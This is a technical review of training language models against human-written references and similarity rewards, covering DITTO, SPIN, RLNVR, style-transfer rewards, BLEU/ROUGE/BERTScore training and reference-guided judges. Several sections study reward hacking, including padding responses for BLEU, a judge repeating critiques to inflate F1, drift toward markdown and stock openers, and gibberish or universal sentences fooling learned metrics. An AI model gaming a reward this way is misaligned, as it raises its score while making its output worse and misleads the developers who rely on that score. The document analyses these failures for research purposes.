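"Show, Don't Tell" tested DITTO on Mistral-7B with seven texts from each of 20 authors, ten who wrote emails and blog posts and ten who wrote news articles. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like a real text by the author. In a separate study, 16 people supplied four emails each, then compared outputs for new email tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

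| Method | Emails and blogs, GPT-4 judge | News, GPT-4 judge | Emails, the writers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, shown the examples | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, prompt written by the user | not run | not run | 46.9% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | not run |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

The last column is the strongest evidence for labelling human text as chosen, because the people who wrote the demonstrations also judged the results. But the demonstrations weren't purely human. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it. The text was a good chosen response because the person had approved it, regardless of whether they or GPT-4 had written the first draft.

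To compare DITTO with DPO, one author also labelled 500 preference pairs. When the pairs came from the original model, DPO on all 500 gave no improvement, presumably because neither response in a pair resembled what the author wanted. When they came from a model already fine-tuned on the author's texts, DPO still needed more than 500 pairs to match DITTO with four demonstrations. This result comes from one person, but it shows an advantage of human text, which can contain something the model would never have produced.

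DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1 to 45.8 per cent when Shaikh and colleagues updated the reference policy in every round, as SPIN does, instead of keeping it fixed. They suspect overfitting, which is a greater danger with DITTO's seven texts than with SPIN's 50,000.

DITTO also made models worse at other tasks. Some replied, "I have no idea how to write code," when asked for a program. An email writer might plausibly say this, and none of the pairs marked it as undesirable. DITTO trains a small, removable set of weights, so Shaikh and colleagues could undo the damage by switching those weights off for unrelated requests.

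### Do readers prefer human text?

The writers in DITTO were judging imitations of their own work. Recent studies of general readers often find that they prefer AI-written text. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI-generated answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3 per cent of comparisons, yet preferred it in 60.4 per cent. Labelling every human answer as preferred would have disagreed with these annotators more often than labelling at random. The annotators answered both questions on the same screen, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

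Two studies found similar margins. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), evaluators chose the language model's reply over a person's in 66 per cent of trials. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), about 62 per cent of 495 ratings by 99 readers favoured the model's article, both for clarity and for including the necessary information. The human ratings of SLiC-HF's summaries also favoured the model's text.

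Human writers do better on other tasks. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) followed a conversation over 23 turns, and in 20 of them fewer than half of the participants chose the model's reply. The share choosing it ranged from 5 to 68 per cent across turns, so labelling the same side as preferred at every turn would often have been wrong. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that human essays tend to be more coherent and sincere, while models often adopt an instructive tone. It also reports that people do not always prefer human texts, and treats being human-like and being liked by humans as separate aims.

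Whether human-written text should be the preferred answer in training depends on how it compares with what the model being trained would write. A carefully written essay may almost always be better than a small model's answer, while a hurried forum reply may be worse than a strong model's. SPIN prefers the human text in both cases. Its update formula makes a text more probable relative to others when the text is more probable in the dataset than under the model, regardless of its quality. Once the model writes better than the people in the dataset, further training should therefore move its writing back towards theirs.

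Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed human target limits performance, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes SPIN as recovering a policy at the level of the demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can outperform its demonstrator under a certain condition, but checking that condition would require knowing the demonstrator's true reward function.

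### Telling human from machine

Even when the human answer is better, the model may learn to copy features other than those that make it better. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's and language models' survey answers about how drone operators should handle personal data. People's answers had a median of 12 words and one theme, while models' answers had a median of 31 words and four themes. The models' answers also resembled one another more closely. If these answers were paired for preference training, with the human answer as the preferred one, a model could lower its loss considerably by writing less and covering fewer points.

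A trivial habit can outweigh correctness in telling human text from a model's. In SPIN, the ideal way to do this is to score each text by $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$. Suppose people leave place names in lower case in 30 per cent of answers and the model does so in 1 per cent. Using lower case then scores $\log(0.30/0.01) = 3.4$ and using capitals scores $\log(0.70/0.99) = -0.35$, a difference of 3.75. If people are right 90 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent, the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one is only 0.81. Capitalisation is then over four times as strong a sign of which text is human, provided the two features are independent. At SPIN's stopping point, the model would match people on both features, leaving names in lower case in 30 per cent of answers and being wrong in 10 per cent.

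Examples from Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens. In one, they asked about commuting in Southampton. The starting model capitalised the name and gave precise percentages that it may have made up. The dataset's answer says that current data are unavailable and writes "southampton" in lowercase. After training, the model improved by leaving out the percentages and saying that it lacked the latest statistics, but it also wrote "southampton".

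Something similar happened with a question about the economy of Horsham, another English town. The dataset's answer again says the data are unavailable and gives no figures. By iteration 2, the model had learned to open with the same kind of disclaimer, but then quoted growth forecasts of 2.3 and 2.8 per cent. These are only two examples, and the quirks came from another model's text, but typos and formatting in human text could spread in the same way. Training on pairs matched for length and layout would show how much of SPIN's gain depends on such features.

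### Similarity to posts that readers liked

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, use readers' reactions to decide which human texts are worth imitating. They collected posts that linked to articles on Bluesky, a social network, and gave each post 9 points per repost, 4 per reply and 1 per like. From this total they subtract the average for up to five of the same user's recent posts with links, so that popular accounts don't have an automatic advantage. They then rescale the results to give each past post $y'$ a weight $w(y')$, from 0 for the least successful to 1 for the most successful. The reward for a new post $y$ is

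$$R(y) = \max_{y' \in H}\left[\cos(\mathbf{e}_y, \mathbf{e}_{y'})\, w(y')\right],$$

where $H$ is the set of past posts and $\mathbf{e}$ is a sentence embedding.

Suppose a new post has a similarity of 0.4 to the most successful past post, which has a weight of 1, and 0.9 to a post with a weight of 0.5. Multiplying similarity by weight gives 0.40 and 0.45, and the reward is the larger value, 0.45. A post that closely copies a middling one can therefore receive a higher reward than a post that loosely resembles the best one.

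The weights are also sensitive to outliers. If one viral post has a score of 1,000 and the rest score between 0 and 50, no other post has a weight above 0.05. The reward then depends almost entirely on similarity to the viral post, even for an article on a different subject. Sentence embeddings mostly represent what a text is about, but a post may have succeeded because of a joke, its timing or the public mood that day.

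The evidence that RLNVR works is thin. Krishnan and Evans trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. After about 100 steps of their first run, all eight responses to a prompt were identical and contained only a headline and a link. Identical responses get identical rewards, so every advantage was 0 and the similarity reward no longer changed the model. When they added penalties for repetition and similar faults, the penalties outweighed the reward, and the model began to output its own instructions instead of posts.

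After further changes, Krishnan and Evans compared a trained model with the original on six prompts. Ratings rose from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 5 for social media format and from 3.1 to 4.7 for potential engagement. They report that every response was complete, although one of the six they print stops mid-sentence. They call the improvements qualitative observations, and leave live posting, human evaluation and a comparison with fine-tuning on successful posts to future work. The experiment shows that such a reward can change how a small model writes, but not that readers would respond better to the result.

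### Matching an author's style

When the task is to imitate an author, resemblance is part of what the user asked for, so a letter that is clearer and better organised than anything the author wrote fails as an imitation. Style imitation still needs a similarity measure that responds to the author's style rather than the subject, and usually a separate check that the text keeps its meaning. For most other requests, a human answer is only one example of a good response, so resemblance to it is indirect evidence of quality.

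An early reward used word statistics. *Incorporating Stylistic Lexical Preferences in Generative Language Models* (2020) measures how far six features of a generated text's vocabulary are from the target author's averages. The reward is $1/(\text{error} + \epsilon)$, so halving this error roughly doubles the reward. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Later methods use authorship embeddings, which place texts by the same author close together whatever they are about. *TAROT* (2024) uses one in reverse, to hide who wrote a text. Its reward for a rewritten text $y$ of an original $x$ is

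$$R = \cos(\mathbf{m}_x, \mathbf{m}_y) + 1 - \cos(\mathbf{a}_x, \mathbf{a}_y),$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is a general embedding that represents meaning and $\mathbf{a}$ is an authorship embedding. An unchanged copy earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A text that has nothing in common with the original, with both cosines at 0, also earns 1. A rewrite that keeps most of the meaning (0.9) and loses much of the style (0.4) earns 1.5. To imitate an author instead, a developer could reward closeness to the authorship embedding of that author's texts.

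*Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization* (2024) introduces ASTRAPOP, a method for rewriting a text in another author's style with a reward that doesn't measure whether meaning is preserved. The reward adds a score for moving towards the new author's style to a score for moving away from the original author's, with a penalty based on length. Training with PPO, DPO or CPO (a relative of DPO) raised both style scores but made the rewrites less similar in meaning to the originals. The trained models still preserved meaning better than every baseline except SFT. The paper attributes the limited loss of meaning to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. DPO and CPO gave better overall results than PPO.

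It is also hard to know whether a style score measures only style. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains models to write like classic authors, using a reward that combines style similarity with smaller checks on content and completeness. The style measure began as an embedding model for finding texts on related subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it may still respond to shared words and topics. A story about whaling could therefore score well as an imitation of Melville even if its prose did not resemble his.

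To judge how much resemblance is enough, the same paper measures how similar in style pairs of genuine texts by one author are, since even these are never identical. It treats the 75th percentile of those scores as a practical upper level. A generated story that scores well above it may be copying the author's phrases or subjects. The training reward, however, is the raw similarity score, which is not capped at that level.

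## Do similarity signals reward superficial features?

Errors in similarity labels can be random or systematic. Random errors are unrelated to any feature the model could learn. For example, a response that uses "begin" may score slightly higher because the writer of the reference answer happened to choose "begin" over "start". Over thousands of prompts, these errors mostly cancel out, so they slow learning without changing what the model learns. Systematic errors add up, just as correct labels do. If a score favours longer responses on most prompts, for example, training makes long responses more common.

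An agreement rate doesn't distinguish a scorer that makes random errors from one that rewards a superficial feature. Suppose responses vary in quality $q$ and in a superficial feature $f$, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A scorer that returns $q$ plus random noise with the same distribution and a scorer that returns $q + f$ both rank 75 per cent of random pairs correctly.

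Training separates them. In the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a reference policy, the policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which moves the mean of a normal distribution by $1/\beta$ here. With the noisy scorer, only quality rises. With the other, quality and the feature both rise by $1/\beta$. Suppose readers don't mind the feature in ordinary amounts but dislike an excess, so that a response's true value is $q - 0.1f^2$. The average value then changes by

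$$\frac{1}{\beta} - \frac{0.1}{\beta^2}.$$

This peaks at 2.5 when $1/\beta = 5$, falls to 0 when $1/\beta = 10$, and is negative after that. The training score rises throughout. On ordinary pairs the $0.1f^2$ term is too small to affect the agreement rate much, so a test before training would miss the problem.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the same sequence in more general terms. Early in training, responses that score highly are usually good. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards text on which the score is unreliable. The survey suggests that superficial features come first because they are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning.

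### An accurate measure that failed in training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained LLM judges that write critiques of two responses before choosing the better one. Human critiques of the same responses served as reference answers. Another language model listed the points in each critique and counted how many matched.

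They first tested several measures on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or flawed. Recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made, gave the right verdict on 46 of them. F1 on the same points was right on 42, and precision on 39. Asking a language model directly whether the critique was correct was right on 36. Recall was the most accurate of these four methods, though the sample is small.

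When Wang and colleagues used recall as a reward, the judge learned to write far too many critiques, because an extra critique could raise recall but never lower it. The judge's benchmark results fell even as the reward rose.

F1 should prevent this, because irrelevant points lower precision. In runs of 150 steps, judges trained with F1 chose the better response more often than judges trained only on whether their choice was right. In longer runs, though, the judge started to repeat the same critique. Its output became very long and the similarity reward kept rising, while its choices got worse.

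Repetition could raise F1. Suppose the human made two points, and the judge makes one of them plus an irrelevant one. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.50. If the judge repeats the matching point nine times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 10/11 and F1 to 0.65. The paper's reward required an F1 above 0.5, so repetition would turn a failure into a success. BLEU's clipping is meant to prevent this kind of double counting. Wang and colleagues eventually told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

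They also trained a model to predict the similarity reward for examples without a human critique. When they left this model unchanged during training, its accuracy gradually fell because the judge's critiques no longer resembled those it had learned from. Regular updates kept it accurate. BLEU and ROUGE have no parameters to go out of date, but their agreement with human judgments can also change as the responses change.

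### Copied wording

During training, a model receives the prompt but not the reference answer, so it can't copy the answer. But it can learn phrases that occur in many reference answers, and it can repeat the prompt, since good answers often do. For example, the reference answer about world population opens with a heading that restates the user's question.

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*. As a baseline, they scored each response by its word F1 with the prompt, so an exact copy of the prompt would get a perfect score. They then generated up to 16 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On two of their four benchmarks, the results got worse as the number of candidates grew. A reference answer is a better target than the prompt, but the experiment shows that selecting for shared wording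 can make results worse with only 16 candidates.

In an older example from summarisation, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model on news articles, with human-written summaries as the targets. They used ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, and a mixture of the two. People then rated the model's summaries out of 10.

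| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.2 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Both | 39.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The model trained on the ROUGE reward alone had the highest ROUGE score and by far the least readable summaries. These summaries often ended in short, broken-off sentences. A fragment can still match words in the human summary, and ROUGE does not measure grammar. Adding the fine-tuning loss reduced the ROUGE gain but produced the summaries that people rated highest.

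Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, tested ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, without training on it, by sampling many summaries from a model and keeping the one that scored highest. As the number of samples grew, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with a learned reward model, and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched people's preferences in about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from fine-tuned models, but in only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, when the summaries were better ones from a model trained on human feedback.

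Chang and colleagues later started from a much more fluent model than earlier work had, compared responses to the same prompt, and made only 1,250 small updates. BLEU also rewards matching sequences of up to four words, so broken sentences earn less reward than they would under a count of single words. The older failures therefore don't show that BLEU must fail today, but the newer success comes from a short run, and nobody knows whether it would continue in a long one.

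### Length

BLEU rewards padding up to a point. Suppose a response has $c$ words and the reference answer has $r$. If the response gains words that match nothing, its matches stay the same and each precision falls roughly in proportion to $1/c$. As long as the response is shorter than the reference answer, the brevity penalty shrinks at the same time, so

$$\text{BLEU} \propto \frac{e^{1-r/c}}{c} \quad \text{for } c \le r.$$

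This expression increases until $c = r$. With a 400-word reference answer, adding 200 useless words to a 200-word response raises its BLEU score by about 36 per cent. Once the response is as long as the reference answer, further padding lowers the score. Useless words lower word F1 at any length. Recall never penalises extra words, and RefAlign's responses grew longer under a reward based on it.

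Chang and colleagues measured the length and style of their models' responses on all four benchmarks, including repetition (the share of one- to four-word phrases that occur more than once) and the use of markdown (markup for headings, bold type and code).

| Starting model | Training | Tokens per response | Repetition | Responses with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 947 | 20.1% | 48.3% |
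| Qwen2.5-7B | Learned reward model | 554 | 13.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BLEU | 686 | 15.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SFT | 1,260 | 22.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Learned reward model | 701 | 15.9% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BLEU | 922 | 19.5% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 675 | 17.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Learned reward model | 764 | 16.0% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BLEU | 578 | 18.9% | 62.1% |

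With both Qwen models, training on BLEU produced longer responses than training on the reward model but much shorter ones than SFT. With Llama, it produced the shortest responses of the three methods. The ceiling at the reference answer's length may have helped limit response length, since no reference answer in the training pool had more than 512 tokens.

The BLEU models repeated themselves slightly more than the reward-model ones in all three cases, by between 2 and 4 points. Longer texts tend to repeat more phrases, which could explain the difference for Qwen but not for Llama, where the BLEU model wrote the shortest responses and still had the highest rate of repetition. One possible reason is that repeated text lowers the BLEU score only a little while a response is still shorter than its reference answer.

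On short factual questions, the reward model encouraged longer responses than BLEU did. Responses to FreshQA averaged 234 tokens after training with the reward model, 125 after BLEU and 87 after SFT. When asked for the age of the world's oldest living person, the model trained with the reward model gave a four-step derivation that included subtracting 1903 from 2023. That model's responses also had the lowest factual precision of the three.

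### Formatting and stock openings

BLEU counts markup symbols as tokens, so a response can score higher by using the same headings and bullet points as the reference answer. This is sometimes appropriate, because layout can be part of the instruction. In one Chatbot Arena conversation, a user asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and wanted the reply as a JSON object, a structured data format. The reference answer followed that format. Both responses correctly called the advice fraudulent, but the one in JSON got a BLEU score of 8.7 out of 100 and the one in plain sentences got 2.7. The user also preferred the JSON response.

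In the table above, BLEU led to more markdown than SFT on the same reference answers, but less than the reward model. The results for each benchmark are more revealing. With Qwen2.5-7B, these were the shares of responses that contained markdown:

| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard, first version | Arena-Hard, second version | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.8% | 74.8% | 45.5% | 38.5% |
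| BLEU | 51.3% | 93.4% | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| Learned reward model | 92.5% | 98.2% | 92.7% | 85.6% |

The model trained with BLEU varies its use of markdown with the type of prompt, much as the SFT model does, whereas the model trained with a reward model formats nearly everything. A similarity signal ties formatting to what a reference answer to the same prompt would contain. BLEU training still led to more markdown than SFT did, so BLEU may also overstate the value of markdown. Without figures for the starting models, it isn't clear how much of the markdown use came from training.

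After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6 per cent of its responses with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1 per cent with it. Reward hacking is an unlikely explanation, because fewer than 1 per cent of the reference answers contain the phrase and BLEU could hardly have rewarded it for matching. Chang and colleagues think it more likely that GRPO amplified a tendency already latent in the Qwen models. The phrase was rare in the starting models' output and in every version of Llama.

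Models trained with the learned reward model also often began responses with a particular word, but it was "Sure!", which opened 70.6 per cent of the smaller Qwen model's responses and 35.2 per cent of the larger one's. The choice of reward may have influenced the word, since GRPO alone might be expected to produce the same one under both rewards, but chance early in training could also explain the difference.

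One possible explanation is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. A pretrained model sometimes ignores the request, and a response that opens with "Certainly!" is probably more likely to be a real attempt at an answer. Such responses would score above their group's average because of their content, and GRPO would reinforce the opener along with it. BLEU would barely penalize the opener, because two unmatched tokens don't lower the score of a response that is shorter than its reference answer, and they lower the score of a longer, 200-token response by only about 1 per cent. If this is right, the opener is superficial but doesn't itself raise the score, so using it isn't reward hacking in the usual sense.

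### The right topic with the wrong content

A wrong answer usually shares most of its vocabulary with a right one. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* gives a measure of how well a reward based on topic alone can work. In its main method, a small language model reads only a response and guesses the instruction that produced it. The reward is the word F1 between the guess and the real instruction, so the instruction takes the place of a reference answer.

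The researchers tested the method on RewardBench 2, where a scorer has to pick the best of four responses and random guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Averaged over 13 small models, the method succeeded 59.6 per cent of the time on prompts that test whether a response stays on topic, but only 27.9 per cent on factual accuracy, 27.2 per cent on mathematics and 23.3 per cent on precise instructions. It was much better at detecting off-topic responses than at detecting errors in on-topic ones, where it performed close to chance.

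Part of this weakness comes from the guessing step. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" suggest the same question, so no similarity measure applied to the guess could tell them apart. Comparison with a reference answer does better because the reference contains "Canberra", but it still treats the name as one word among many.

The paper also compared similarity measures. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaged over four models from the Qwen3 family.

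| Measure used to compare the two instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU, without the brevity penalty | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, asked for a similarity score | 31.8% |
| Cosine of RoBERTa-large embeddings | 27.7% |

Word F1, the simplest measure, ranked first. The researchers suggest that embeddings score near misses too highly. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar vectors but are different places. A request to list three causes of the French Revolution is close in meaning to a request for an overview focused on its causes, but a good response to one may be a poor response to the other. Word F1 penalises both differences.

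This result doesn't transfer directly to reference answers. Instructions are short, and a few key words can determine the task. A long answer can be worded in many more ways, so the tolerance for different wording that hurts embeddings here could become an advantage. The lead over BERTScore is also small, and BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models. The gap of nearly 10 points to RoBERTa embeddings is much stronger evidence, but the original RoBERTa-large is a weak choice for comparing whole texts, and an encoder trained for that purpose might have done better.

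### Negation and numbers

Embeddings also have trouble with small words that reverse the meaning, like the missing "not" in the drug example. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This Is Not Correct!*, found that metrics built on language models underestimate how much a negation changes a sentence. They created a dataset of sentences paired with their negations and used it to fine-tune a sentence-embedding model and BLEURT. Both became much more sensitive to negation and kept their performance on other kinds of change. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from training data, so an off-the-shelf encoder may have it even if a specialised one does not.

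Numbers cause a similar problem. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled to represent numerical details, such as whether a market share grew by 2 per cent or 20 per cent. The embeddings of two such sentences mostly encode their shared topic, growth in market share.

Changing a number lowers a word-overlap score only slightly. Suppose a 200-word response matches its reference answer exactly, and one number in the middle is then changed. One word, two two-word sequences, three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences no longer match. The four precisions fall by 0.5 to 2 per cent each, and BLEU falls by about 1.3 per cent. Replacing "big" with "large" would lower it by the same amount. In the earlier padding example, useless words raised the score by 36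 per cent, a gain that could easily hide this drop.

Yet the BLEU-trained model made the most precise factual claims in Chang and colleagues' tests. This may be because BLEU penalizes a wrong figure slightly but consistently, whereas its penalty for an unusual synonym depends on which words the writer of the reference answer chose. Over 40,000 scored responses, a small but consistent advantage for correct names and dates could outweigh larger, random effects. The effect of length, unlike that of synonyms, is both large and consistent.

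### Convergence on one answer

When several good answers differ, average embedding similarity favours a response that lies between them. In a more extreme case, a single response could score well on any prompt.

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to maximise their samples' expected scores under various metrics. Training with BLEURT could lead a model to produce a sentence that was unrelated to the source but scored highly against almost any reference translation. They found the same weakness in BARTScore, another metric based on a language model. They traced it to biases in the metrics' training data and to how the metrics compute scores. Adding a token-level constraint made the metrics more robust and improved the translations.

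A single sentence shouldn't get high BLEU scores against thousands of unrelated reference answers, because it can't share many four-word sequences with all of them. BLEURT is a neural network, and it can give some bad answers high scores whatever the reference answer is.

Milder convergence would be harder to notice. On WildBench's creative tasks, where it should do the most harm, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.3 before training to 66.7 with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 with SFT. Llama scored 66.4 with BLEU and 63.3 with the reward model. Training with a single reference answer per prompt therefore didn't lower the quality of creative responses. But the benchmark's judge scores each response separately, so a model that gave every story the same plot wouldn't lose points. A better test would sample many responses to one prompt and measure how much they differ.

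The work on human critiques has some evidence against convergence. Judges trained using similarity to human critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the validation set, while judges trained only on the final choice used 1,633. The judges trained on critiques used more specific criticism, such as "incorrect" and "unrelated", while the others relied more on general praise, such as "comprehensive" and "clear". Longer critiques would also contain more distinct words, so the count may exaggerate the difference. Still, each human critique was about two particular responses, so the judge had to write something specific to match it. Convergence is probably more likely when the reference answers are alike.

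### Errors shared with learned reward models

Learned reward models have many of the same faults. Raters often prefer long, well-formatted and agreeable responses, and a model trained on their choices learns to reward those features even when they add nothing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists long-windedness, flattery and formatting tricks among the most common results of reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising against their own reward model improved summaries at first but eventually made them worse. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a top-ranked reward model can score meaningless text above good answers.

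The clearest errors that similarity metrics and reward models share involve length and formatting. Chatbot Arena users tend to favour longer responses, so any signal that matches their votes will probably reward length to some extent. BLEU can pick up this preference from long reference answers, while a reward model can learn it from the votes. When a language model writes the reference answers, it may also pass on formatting habits it learned from the reward model used to train it.

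Other errors occur mainly with one kind of signal. A similarity signal penalises a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference answer, and it rewards a response for repeating the reference's mistakes. A reward model can avoid both errors because it doesn't compare responses with a reference. But a reward model may score flattery higher on every prompt, while BLEU does so only where the reference flatters. The reference also changes from prompt to prompt, so a model trained on BLEU can't learn one string of words that always scores well. BLEU combined with a reward model agreed with users more often than either did alone, which suggests that many of their errors don't overlap.

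Errors shared by the reward and the reference answers are the hardest to detect with current benchmarks. The LLM judges that score those benchmarks also tend to favour long responses, so they can give a model higher scores for the same fault. Human comparisons of responses with similar lengths and no markup would better isolate content. Chang and colleagues removed only the opening phrases before annotators compared responses, so length and layout could still have influenced the result.

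## Can references be used without rewarding mere resemblance?

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore compare a response with the whole reference answer, so a heading can count as much as a dosage. Newer methods still use a reference answer, but more selectively. The simplest has a language model make the comparison.

### LLM judges that see the reference answer

Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts for a judge that compares responses with the help of a reference answer. With RefEval, the judge decides which of two responses follows the instruction better, using the reference to check facts and to see what a successful answer looks like. With RefMatch, the judge decides which response is more similar to the reference.

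They tested both prompts on 1,385 pairs of responses that people had already compared. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged each pair twice, once in each order. The table gives the models' average agreement with the human choices.

| Prompt | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
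| Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference answer | 83.4% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| LLMBar's prompt, with reference answer | 85.5% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| HREF's prompt, with reference answer | 85.3% | 62.3% | 76.5% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| RefMatch | 84.6% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 80.4% | 77.7% |
| RefEval | 86.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 79.1% |

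RefMatch judges responses only on their similarity to the reference answer, yet it performs nearly as well as RefEval. One reason is that its judge sees the instruction, which BLEU and BERTScore don't use. The prompt tells the judge to first identify which parts of the reference answer matter, and not to count shared words or layout if a response doesn't follow the instruction. So if the reference answer is "The drug is not safe for children," the judge can treat a missing "not" as decisive.

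These directions seem to matter as much as the reference answer. The two older prompts include a reference answer but give little guidance on using it, and they improved on their reference-free versions by only about 2 points. On LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse response was designed to look more appealing, both did worse with a reference answer than the new prompt did without one.

Weaker judges usually gained the most from RefEval, which raised Mistral-Nemo from 63.7 to 73.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B from 71.8 to 79.4, but Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.6 to 85.9. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 83.3 to 82.4 in the paper's table, although the paper states that every judge improved.

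GPT-4o scored 86.8 per cent with the reference-free prompt. With reference answers it had written itself, it scored 87.6 per cent using RefEval and 84.6 using RefMatch. A capable judge gains little from its own answer, and an instruction to match that answer may stop it from recognising a good alternative. References from weaker models also helped less. On the four datasets used for this test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2 per cent without a reference answer and 83.4 with answers from a model a tenth of its size.

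Shi and colleagues compared every pair of responses in training, which takes a lot of computation. Five responses to a prompt make ten pairs, so the judge reads each response four times and the reference answer ten times. Eight responses make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120, so the method is computationally demanding for GRPO. Rating each response separately from 1 to 5 avoids this growth, but agreement with people drops to 73.6 per cent, which is still above the 67.8 per cent for separate ratings without a reference answer.

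The extra judging helped in the DPO experiments, where RefEval labels roughly matched those of a learned reward model. But mistakes in the reference answer can mislead the judge, because the prompt describes that answer as factually correct. To test the effect of such mistakes, an expert revised 23 of GPT-4o's reference answers without seeing the responses. GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval on LLMBar-Adversarial rose from 86.8 to 88.4 per cent, or about five more correct choices out of 319. The test favours the revised answers, because the researchers picked cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly.

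Both prompts also discourage content that goes beyond the reference answer. This guards against padding, but a response that adds a useful warning could lose to one that omits it.

### A small scorer trained on ratings

A much smaller model can also learn to make the comparison. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced PrefBERT in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. This 150-million-parameter model reads the reference answer and the response together and predicts a quality rating, much as BLEURT does. They trained it on about 19,000 examples, rescaling each 1–5 rating $s$ to $(s-1)/4$.

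They then ran GRPO with PrefBERT and three other rewards, starting from the chat versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. The prompts came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and two sets of general instructions. GPT-4 rated the trained models' responses from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated responses from the 3B models without knowing which model wrote them. The last two columns describe the 3B models.

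| Training | GPT-4 rating, 1.5B | GPT-4 rating, 3B | Human rating, 3B | Words per response | Responses with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 28.9% |
| SFT on reference answers | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 16.0% |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 21.9% |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24.0% |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 66.8% |
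| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81.3% |

GPT-4 rated both models lower after training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward than before training. The reference answers are a likely cause. Some were casual Reddit replies and others came from an older OpenAI model, and SFT on them also lowered the ratings sharply. Rewarding resemblance to such answers trains a good model to imitate them. PrefBERT also takes the reference answer as input, but because it was trained on ratings, it may be able to give a high score to a response that is better than the reference.

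The results for the learned reward model show why human ratings are needed. GPT-4 gave the 3B model trained with it the highest rating, but human annotators rated that model second to last. Its responses had reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60 of training, and the annotators found them too wordy.

PrefBERT's advantage in human evaluations is less certain. The paper must contain an error, because PrefBERT's average human rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.60 and 3.50). Those three ratings average 3.55, which would be a clearer lead over ROUGE-L's 3.31. But when annotators ranked the models, PrefBERT and ROUGE-L almost tied, with overall win rates of 17.4 and 17.1 per cent.

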